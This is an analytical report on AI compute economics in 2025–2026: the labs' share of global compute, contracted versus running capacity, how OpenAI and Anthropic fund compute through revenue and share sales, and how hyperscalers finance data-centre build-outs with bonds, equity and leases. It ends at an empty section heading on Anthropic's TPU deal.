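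Anthropic's split of compute spending changed in the opposite direction. Serving paying customers took at most 44% of the total in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. Free use of Claude could add up to 5 percentage points in the first period and 7 in the second. That leaves at least 51% for training, research and internal use in the first period and at least 66% in the second.

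Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute. Efficiency improvements may have held down the cost of serving its models, which rose only 2.3-fold while revenue rose 14-fold. Anthropic was also short of chips and restricted free use of some products, so the 27% figure reflects its choices as well as demand.

Shares of spending only approximate shares of chips, because chips differ in price. Anthropic also excludes its staff's use of Claude from the cost of serving customers, although this use is technically inference.

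### Less than half of the world's compute

The five laboratories had an estimated 38% of the AI computing capacity running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take a quarter to install. Their estimated total was 6.1 million H100e, out of about 16 million. Epoch AI had already concluded in May 2026, from more tentative figures, that the share was probably below half.

A longer installation time would raise the share. If installation took two quarters, only 12 million H100e would have been running, and the total of 6.1 million would be 51% of that. But the estimates for DeepMind and Meta would also fall, to about 1.3 and 0.8 million, because they start from chips that their parent companies had bought. That would reduce the total to 5.6 or 5.7 million, or 47%.

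With 16 million H100e running, the five would need 8 million to be using half of it. The upper ends of their intervals add up to 8.8 million, so nearly every estimate would have to be far too low. This is unlikely, though it could happen if the estimates shared an error. Including Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models would raise the share to at most about 41%.

However, the laboratories' share is rising. Their combined compute was equivalent to about 21% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2024 and 31% by the end of 2025.

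Accounting for the rest is harder. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of the Google and Meta fleets with its finding that about 10% of compute has ended up in China:

| User at the end of 2025 | Compute in operation (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| The five laboratories | 6.1 |
| Google, outside DeepMind | 1.8 |
| Meta, outside its laboratory | 0.8 |
| Users in China | 1.6 |
| Everyone else | 5.7 |
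| World | 16 |

Google's row includes TPUs that it rents to Anthropic, which the first row already counts, so the remainder is probably somewhat larger than 5.7 million. Epoch AI does not divide the remainder among users. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, and people working on image generation, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, and Epoch AI does not know how much compute they use to do so. The conclusion that the five laboratories had less than half is therefore much more certain than any account of who had the rest.

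### Capacity announced, contracted and running

Laboratories announce new computing capacity in gigawatts years before most of it exists. An announcement may state only an intention, while a contract obliges the supplier to deliver the capacity and the laboratory to pay for it, usually with conditions. Laboratories can train and serve models only on capacity that is already running.

The largest recent agreements are at very different stages. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes Anthropic's April 2026 agreements, one with Amazon and one with Google and Broadcom. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) gives the size of the Colossus 1 agreement, and IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* covers its later expansion. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports OpenAI's largest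 lease, and ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports a smaller agreement for AMD chips.

| Parties | Date | Capacity | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | Contract runs to 2036; target of 1 GW of Trainium running in 2026 |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | About 3.5 GW | Contracted for 2027 to 2031 |
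| Anthropic and SpaceX | May 2026 | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus 2 | Partly running; Anthropic expected full delivery in December |
| Anthropic and SpaceX, possible expansion | November 2026 | 10 GW | No announced contract |
| OpenAI and SB Energy | August 2026 | 10 GW | Campus leased |
| OpenAI and TensorWave | Late 2026 | 457 MW | Contracted, with delivery from 2027 to early 2028 |

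People use these numbers loosely, as the possible SpaceX expansion shows. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said Anthropic had told the company it would most likely need an extra 10 GW, though SpaceX had only 1.7 GW in total at the end of September. 22V Research (2026), citing Broadcom's September earnings call, reports that Anthropic's demand would be 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, far more than the April agreement covers.

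OpenAI, which already rented compute from Microsoft and Oracle, signed an agreement with Amazon in February 2026. Much of its new capacity will come from Stargate, its data-centre programme with partners including Oracle and SoftBank. The Abilene site is running, and the New Mexico site, described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, is under construction. OpenAI will use chips owned by Oracle at the New Mexico site. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 5.1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2028, almost three times the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

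Some agreements change who uses existing chips without adding to the world total. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained about 280,000 H100e that SpaceXAI had been using. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, more than at the end of 2025, because Colossus 2 had grown.

The laboratories are still running only a small part of the capacity they have arranged. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counts the agreements Anthropic signed from October 2025. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) gives their total as 14.8 GW, in addition to 1 to 2 GW it had reserved earlier. If Anthropic ends 2026 with 3.5 GW running, that will be about a fifth of the combined total. OpenAI told investors in the spring that it had identified 8 GW and planned for 30 GW by 2030. A person familiar with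 its plans told Kim that OpenAI could see where another 14 GW would come from, which leaves the last 8 GW of the 30 GW with no known source.

Adding up agreements can also overstate the total. Anthropic has separate contracts for chips, buildings and electricity, so the same gigawatt could appear in more than one of them.

Signed agreements can fail, and construction can be delayed. Before its contract with OpenAI, TensorWave agreed in August 2026 to rent up to 650 MW at a campus in Texas, but the parties missed the deadline for completing the deal and the developer ended it. In upstate New York, according to The Indian Express, the company building a data centre for Anthropic had to compete with a football stadium for electricians. It eventually brought in workers from other areas at extra cost. Anthropic, which had wanted larger sites, now considers some as small as 50 MW because they can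 be ready sooner.

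## How OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute

Anthropic now earns almost enough from customers to cover its running costs, while OpenAI earns about half of what it spends. Investors supply the rest. Both companies have also raised far more than they need for this year's compute, because the capacity they have ordered for later years will cost much more. (Google DeepMind does not face this problem directly, since its parent company pays for its chips.)

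### The compute bills

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, which Epoch AI cites. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In November 2026, Josh You estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

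The end points alone give similar rates. Anthropic's third-quarter spending is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, and about 3.1 years separate the middle of 2023 from the middle of that quarter:

(40 ÷ 0.433)^(1/3.1) ≈ 4.3-fold a year

OpenAI's compute bill was about $6.8 billion in 2024 and is planned to reach $50 billion in 2026, an average increase of 2.7-fold a year. The increase was 2.4-fold in the first year and is planned to be 3.1-fold in the second. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included the expensive short-term capacity mentioned earlier, which raised its bill more than its supply of chips.

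Epoch AI based its finding that compute is the largest cost on three AI developers. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January to September 2025) | Z.ai (January to June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute's share | 70% | 57% | 62% |

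The two Chinese companies' figures come from their stock-market documents. Epoch AI compiled Anthropic's figure from press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections. That figure, 70%, is well above the 54 to 62% range in Epoch AI's primer on AI chips, but Anthropic's later stock-market filing supports it. According to the filing, Anthropic had $1.16 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $2.14 billion in the first half of 2025. It spent $2.33 billion on compute, which was 71% of its operating expenses.

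That share has since fallen. The table uses the filing's figures as reported by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and You's figure for third-quarter compute.

| Anthropic | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) | Compute's share of expenses | Revenue per dollar of compute |
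|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | −2.1 | 71% | $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | −1.7 | 53% | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 | 53% | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | nearly 10 | −0.6 | about 57% | about $1.70 |

Compute's share fell partly because other costs grew faster. Spending on sales and marketing, which includes the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling Claude, rose 16-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

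### Revenue

Both companies usually describe their sales as a run rate. The most reliable figures are in Anthropic's filing, because securities law makes the company liable for errors in it.

| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion (company) | about $0.09 billion (InterCapital, for January 2024) |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion (company) | $1 billion (InterCapital) |
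| End of 2025 | over $20 billion (company) | $9 billion (company) |
| Early April 2026 | | over $30 billion (company) |
| Late May 2026 | | $47 billion (InterCapital) |
| July to August 2026 | over $40 billion (press reports) | $65 billion (unnamed source) |
| October 2026 | $50 billion (unnamed source) | $81 billion (filing) |

InterCapital, an investment firm, compiled its series from company statements and press reports. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) collects the summer figures. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* repeats the $50 billion figure for OpenAI from a Reuters source.

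Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's by the middle of the year, though it called this an aggressive extrapolation. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI by then, but its lead is smaller than it appears because the two companies count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part of its own cloud sales that the cloud company passes on to it. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder.

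You and Bye prefer to combine the two companies' run rates, which removes the effect of one taking customers from the other. The combined rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. You and Bye see some signs of slowing within the year, but think the dates and amounts are too uncertain to measure it.

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, while its compute costs grew 3.8-fold. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in that half-year, although some of this came from the timing of payments. *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) says that revenue at the AI giants is not keeping pace with spending, which is a fair description of OpenAI but a poor one of Anthropic.

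The $80.7 billion net loss in that headline is a poor measure of Anthropic's need for money, because about $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes become more valuable as Anthropic does, and the company has to record that increase as a loss.

OpenAI's losses use up cash. Its revenue rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, and its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. OpenAI spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, so most users add to the compute bill without paying for a subscription.

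Anthropic's revenue is also less dependable than its compute bills. About 80% of its sales in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models, and two customers reportedly provided a fifth of the total. Meta, one of its largest customers, wants to use Claude less as it develops its own models, according to Khaleej Times. But many of Anthropic's compute contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

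### Equity

OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the most money by selling shares. In 2026 they raised about $309 billion in four share sales, nearly four times their combined compute bill for the year if Anthropic's fourth-quarter bill is similar to its third-quarter one.

| Date | Company | Amount ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | OpenAI | 122 | 852 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 65 | 965 |
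| November 2026 | OpenAI | 15 | 1,250 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (stock-market listing) | 107 | about 1,500, fully diluted |

Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's March round, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Two-thirds of the money came from companies that sell chips or computing capacity to AI laboratories. Anthropic also depends on its suppliers for capital. Amazon committed to invest a further $25 billion in the company a month before the May round reported by Your AI Reference (2026).

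OpenAI had wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November round, but lowered its target when AI shares fell, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* lists Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and Sequoia among the investors. Sources later told CNBC that the round had raised $15 billion. OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027.

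Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Prospective buyers had lowered their estimates of its value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Anthropic nevertheless sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day.

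Some of the $107 billion goes to existing shareholders rather than the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, shows them selling 23.6 million of the shares, worth about $2 billion at the final price. If Anthropic's compute bill kept growing 4-fold a year from the current $40 billion, the remaining $105 billion would cover it for only about 13 months without help from revenue.

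Investors are paying for revenue that the companies expect years from now. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a margin of 40 to 50% after the direct cost of providing the service. That margin looks easy to reach. PitchBook had estimated Anthropic's margin at 44%, but the filing shows that 85% of revenue was left after the cost of serving customers, and 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing.

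The revenue condition is much harder to judge. Goldman Sachs forecasts that Anthropic's revenue will reach $636 billion in 2030, while William Blair forecasts $414 billion, according to an Economist report relayed in Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*. William Blair's forecast deserves more weight because the investment bank had no role in the listing, whereas Goldman helped to sell the shares. Revenue of $414 billion would satisfy PitchBook's condition for a $965 billion valuation, but the shares ended their first day at a fully diluted value of $1.8 trillion.

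### Spending plans to 2030

OpenAI's planned compute spending to 2030 has grown during 2026, with successive press reports putting it at about $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion. *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) used the $750 billion figure in September. OpenAI also reportedly expects to spend nearly $280 billion more cash than it takes in by 2030, twice what it raised from investors in 2026.

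Large as these totals are, they imply much slower growth than today's. If the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and begins with $50 billion in 2026, the remaining four years have to add up to $806 billion:

50 × (r + r² + r³ + r⁴) = 806, so r ≈ 1.64

Compute spending would then grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, reaching about $360 billion in 2030. At that rate, it would be about $134 billion in 2028, close to the $121 billion in an older projection reported by SaaStr. SaaStr also reports a projected OpenAI loss of $85 billion for 2028.

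OpenAI has told investors that it expects $446 billion of revenue in 2030. If revenue grew steadily to that level from the $35 billion expected this year, it would total about $910 billion over the five years, slightly more than the planned spending on compute. With a cash burn of $280 billion, that would leave about $330 billion for all other costs, including staff, marketing and Microsoft's share of revenue. The plan depends on this revenue, since OpenAI could not easily raise several hundred billion dollars more if sales fell behind.

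Anthropic's future compute spending is largely committed by contract. Published totals include $517 billion (The Information, September), up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), $807 billion (MarketWatch) and nearly $900 billion (Khaleej Times, November). Anthropic signed more contracts during the autumn, but that explains only part of the difference between these totals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out that MarketWatch added firm obligations to potential spending, and the version of the filing published in October left out the company's own total.

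Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue, but only about 1.3 times its October run rate of $81 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders have provided nearly $50 billion for chips and buildings that Anthropic will lease, so it does not have to buy all the equipment itself.

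### How fast revenue has to grow

Suppose a laboratory has a compute bill C and revenue R, and that investors cover the difference. If the bill triples and revenue grows g-fold, next year's gap will be 3C − gR. This is smaller than the current gap, C − R, when

g > 1 + 2C/R

OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is about $50 billion and its expected revenue is $35 billion, which leaves a gap of $15 billion. If the bill tripled, revenue would have to grow more than 3.9-fold for the gap to shrink. If revenue only tripled too, the gap would grow to $45 billion. OpenAI's revenue run rate roughly tripled in the year to August 2026.

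The threshold is much lower for Anthropic. At third-quarter rates, its bill is $40 billion a year and its revenue is $68 billion, so revenue would need to grow 2.2-fold if the bill tripled, or 2.8-fold if it quadrupled. Its revenue run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, a pace that would produce 4.9-fold growth over a year. One month is very weak evidence, but Anthropic's growth could slow considerably and still meet the condition.

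The calculation leaves out costs other than compute. These wouldn't affect the threshold if they stayed constant, but they will change. In OpenAI's latest quarter, total costs rose by about 24%. Revenue rose by 50%, but it would have had to rise by 61% to keep the loss from growing. If costs and revenue kept growing at these rates, the quarterly loss would level off at about $11 billion and then start to fall in early 2027.

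OpenAI's long-term plan requires slower revenue growth. If compute spending grows 1.64-fold a year, revenue has to grow 1.9-fold a year to keep the gap between them from widening, and the company's forecast for 2030 implies almost exactly that rate. By its own figures, OpenAI will need outside money for several more years, and it will need less only if it buys compute much less aggressively than it does now.

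### How much is it prudent to commit?

OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed publicly about how much compute to order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. He added in February that some companies "have not written down the spreadsheet". Kim and others took him to mean OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI responded in its spring memo to investors, arguing that "compute is now a product constraint" and that Anthropic had been short-sighted.

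Amodei worries that a laboratory that orders too much computing capacity a year or more ahead could go bankrupt if demand is even somewhat lower than expected. Axios' *AI's compute wars* quotes him as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against this. Altman's side worries more about turning customers away, because they may not come back.

According to Anthropic's accounts, each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in $6.80 of revenue, of which about $4.50 remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Anthropic therefore loses a dollar for each dollar of capacity it leaves unused, but a shortage of the same size could lose it several dollars of profit. These are averages, and the customers Anthropic could not serve may have been less profitable than the ones it did. Still, the difference is large enough that a company concerned only with expected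 profit should order more than it thinks it will need. Amodei's argument is about survival, since a company with good odds on every order can still fail if one very large order goes wrong.

The shortage of 2026 confirmed that ordering too little compute is expensive. Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic restricted use at busy times, OpenAI announced that it would double its limits. Anthropic also scheduled training around peak hours. In the third quarter, the extra capacity it bought helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

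It is less clear that the shortage drove customers away for good. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter, but it was also offering discounts and had just released a new model. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue while it was short of chips, largely because programmers wanted its coding tool. Anthropic might have grown even faster with more compute, but OpenAI's larger capacity was not enough to keep OpenAI ahead.

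Anthropic's caution also had benefits. It came close to breaking even and sold shares above its proposed price range, in the same month that OpenAI had to settle for half the money it had wanted. This is weak evidence that investors were rewarding prudence, because they may have preferred the company with higher sales. Anthropic was also lucky that SpaceX had a lot of working capacity to rent out. If nobody had had chips to spare, Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity would have done more damage.

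The danger Amodei described has not occurred, because demand for AI has not yet fallen short of the computing capacity the laboratories ordered. He still regards it as real. Dagens PS' *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* reports that he called computing capacity Anthropic's greatest business dilemma in a conversation with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan.

In practice, Anthropic has moved towards Altman's position. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026, and it has since signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments, including leases. Its stock market filing acknowledges investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", according to the headline of *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026). Anthropic's total commitments are now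 about as large as OpenAI's reported plan, although they run well beyond 2030.

Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. It can leave its contracts with Google and Amazon, worth at least $224.5 billion together, only if the supplier breaks them. Reuters reported that an earlier confidential version of the filing included $518 billion in commitments, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use.

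## How cloud companies and lenders finance the build-out

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies that have already paid to build it. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $305 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 600 times what Anthropic spent on property and equipment. These four used to cover such spending with cash from their other businesses. During 2026 the spending outgrew that cash, and they turned to shareholders, bond buyers and private lenders for more money.

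### What the four largest spenders invest

The four companies' capital expenditure was about $250 billion in 2024 and over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is partly a forecast. It exceeds the four companies' own plans, so it probably includes at least one other large spender. By either count, spending roughly triples from 2024 to 2026.

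| Company | 2025 ($ billion) | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Growth over a year | Plan for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 128 | 78.7 | 118% | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.4 | 51.4 | 114% | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | | 45.2 | about 30% | 170 |
| Meta | 70 to 72 (forecast) | 34.9 | 80% | 135 to 145 |
| Total | | 210 | 84% | 720 to 740 |

Amazon's 2025 figure comes from D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), and Alphabet's comes from IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett's Successor Bets £7.4B on Google*. Meta gave its forecast in October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta to raise $30 billion in its biggest bond sale* (2025). Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its annual accounts have no matching figure. Its growth rate in the table is based on what remains after subtracting the other three companies' figures from the total.

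Amazon will probably spend more than the $220 billion it planned for this year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent $515 billion in the first three quarters, including $132 billion by Alphabet and $86 billion by Meta. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion of its $170 billion for the year in the fourth quarter, so it spent less than $120 billion in the first three. That leaves at least $177 billion for Amazon. To stay within its plan, Amazon would have to cut its spending from $79 billion in the third quarter to about $43 billion in the fourth.

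About three-quarters of the money goes to AI, based on *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025), which attributed to AI $450 billion of the $600 billion that these four companies and Oracle were forecast to spend. The same share of current plans would be about $550 billion. The financial data company FactSet (2026) estimates that processors and servers alone will cost the five companies $380 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Part of that increase pays for more expensive memory rather than more machines.

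The share of spending that goes to AI infrastructure differs between companies. Alphabet's finance chief says it is the vast majority of the company's spending. Amazon's $220 billion in spending also covers robots, satellites and semiconductors, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

### How Alphabet pays for Google DeepMind's compute

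Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, its subsidiary, so the laboratory does not need to raise money from outside investors. Alphabet buys chips and builds data centres with cash from search, advertising, YouTube and cloud services, and DeepMind uses part of the capacity. Alphabet does not report DeepMind's share of the cost separately, so the laboratory's funding can be traced only through company-wide figures.

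Until early 2026 that cash was easily enough. Alphabet's operations brought in $174 billion in the year to March, almost twice its capital expenditure in 2025. The quarterly figures in Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, show how quickly this changed:

| Quarter | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
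| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 27.9 | about 24.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 35.7 | about 10.2 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

The two approximate values are calculated from Alphabet's nine-month and twelve-month totals. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Over the twelve months to September 2026, free cash flow was still positive at $19.7 billion, but 73% lower than a year earlier.

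Two large payments made Alphabet's third-quarter free cash flow look worse than the underlying business. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine dating from 2018, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, and spent $3.2 billion on inventory, largely TPUs for sale to other companies. Without them, free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion. The fine will not recur, but the inventory may keep growing because Alphabet has only recently started selling complete TPU systems.

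Alphabet's free cash flow should be negative in the fourth quarter too. Its plan for the year implies capital expenditure of $63 to $73 billion that quarter. If operating cash flow grows 13% from a year earlier, as it did over the first nine months, it will be about $59 billion, leaving a gap of $4 to $14 billion.

Alphabet has raised far more than it needs to fill gaps of this size. In June 2026 it arranged to sell $84.75 billion of shares, in four parts listed in ABC Money's *Alphabet Capital Raise Upsized to $84.75bn* (2026):

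| Part | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 18 |
| Preferred shares that pay 6.25% a year and convert into ordinary shares in 2029 | 16.75 |
| Private sale to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company | 10 |
| Gradual sale at market prices, from the third quarter | 40 |

Alphabet plans to use about $30 billion from the gradual sale to cover taxes due when employees receive their shares. It would otherwise have paid those taxes from its own cash, so the sale still frees money for data centres.

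In the third quarter, Alphabet received $12.4 billion from its gradual share sale and borrowed $28.7 billion. It bought back none of its own shares, though it had bought some a year earlier. It ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and marketable securities. Alphabet could have paid for its build-out from those reserves for years, so it was raising money by choice. FactSet suggests that one motive for companies was to sell shares before Anthropic and OpenAI asked the same investors for very large sums.

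DeepMind is in a much safer position than a laboratory that depends on its next funding round. But it now competes for capital with Alphabet's shareholders, as well as for chips with Google's cloud customers.

### When investment overtook cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter. It fitted exponential trends to quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year and operating cash 23%, so each year

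1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38

times as large a share of the cash went into investment. At that rate, a company that invests 72% of its operating cash in one year invests all of it the next.

The third-quarter results confirm the projection for the group but not for each company. Trends for single companies were less reliable, and two of them reached negative free cash flow well before Epoch AI's date:

| Company | Projected crossing | Result |
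|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Before June 2026 | Negative free cash flow |
| Amazon | Around June 2026 | Negative in the second and third quarters of 2026 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative from the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still positive |

A single negative quarter is weaker evidence than trends that cross and stay crossed, because cash flow varies with the season and with one-off costs such as Alphabet's fine. Microsoft also looks stronger partly because it leases more of its equipment than the others do. Epoch AI counted only cash payments, and a lease requires little cash up front.

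Press reports often compare figures for different periods. Alphabet's −$9.1 billion and Meta's −$2.1 billion each cover three months, while Amazon's −$42.4 billion covers the twelve months to September (quarterly results, Amazon, 2026). Amazon's figure was +$1.2 billion for the twelve months to March (The Next Web, 2026) and −$7.6 billion for the twelve months to June (advertising.gr, *Amazon*, 2026). The drop between the June and September figures means that Amazon's third quarter was about $35 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025.

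A similar calculation shows that the four largest companies together spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Their combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $150.6 billion over the twelve months to June. The later period includes the third quarter of 2026 instead of the third quarter of 2025, so free cash flow was $88 billion lower in the 2026 quarter. It could have been positive only if the four had more than $88 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet and Meta had $35 billion between them that quarter, and Amazon had only $14.8 billion in that entire year. If the third quarter of 2025 was average for that year, the four companies' free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was about −$36 billion.

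A company can spend more cash than it brings in and still report a profit, because it pays for a server at once but deducts the cost from its profits over several years, a process called depreciation. Amazon's operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion in a year, and Alphabet's rose 30%. Amazon has also recovered from negative free cash flow before, though the current outflow is nearly twice the $23.5 billion that IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* gives for the twelve months to June 2022.

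### Bonds, share sales and leases

The five companies turned first to borrowing. FactSet calculates that their new debt rose from 9% of capital expenditure in their 2024 financial years to 32% in the year to mid-2026. They spent about $490 billion in that year, so their new debt was about $155 billion. Their total debt reached about $700 billion.

For four of the five, this is a modest burden, at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. They can also borrow for a long time. Meta's sale of up to $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 included 40-year bonds that investors expected to yield about 1.4 percentage points more than US government bonds, according to *Meta set to raise $25 bn in its biggest-ever bond sale* (Singh, 2025).

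Oracle raised $43 billion of debt in the financial year that ended in May 2026, largely to build capacity for OpenAI. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest grade that many institutional investors consider safe enough. S&P cited Oracle's negative free cash flow and its dependence on few customers.

Late in 2025, Morgan Stanley expected large technology companies to spend about $3 trillion on data centres by the end of 2028, covering half of it from their own cash and most of the rest from credit markets. Large share sales have since become another source of funding. On 27 October 2026, Meta raised the size of its planned offering to $97.5 billion (Reuters, *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push*, 2026). It priced $25 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of convertible preferred shares straight away. It plans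 to sell the other $60 billion of shares gradually from 2027, on terms it has not yet settled. At the time, Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities, slightly more than its $81 billion of long-term debt.

Leases are a less visible way for cloud companies to use outside capital. An investor pays for the building, and the cloud company promises years of rent. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of Hyperion, Meta's largest data-centre project, and Meta owns 20%. The bond investor PIMCO initially bought much of the project's debt. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of Hyperion and a similar project in Texas at $41 billion. Meta pays a fifth of that and then rents both sites, starting in 2028 for Texas and 2029 for Hyperion, which is in Louisiana.

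Lease commitments do not appear as debt on a company's balance sheet until the lease begins. FactSet puts the five companies' total at about $820 billion, more than their recorded debt. That total excludes orders for equipment and energy. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, over four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. A company with commitments this large cannot quickly stop building if demand weakens.

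### The $34.5 billion deal for Anthropic's TPUs

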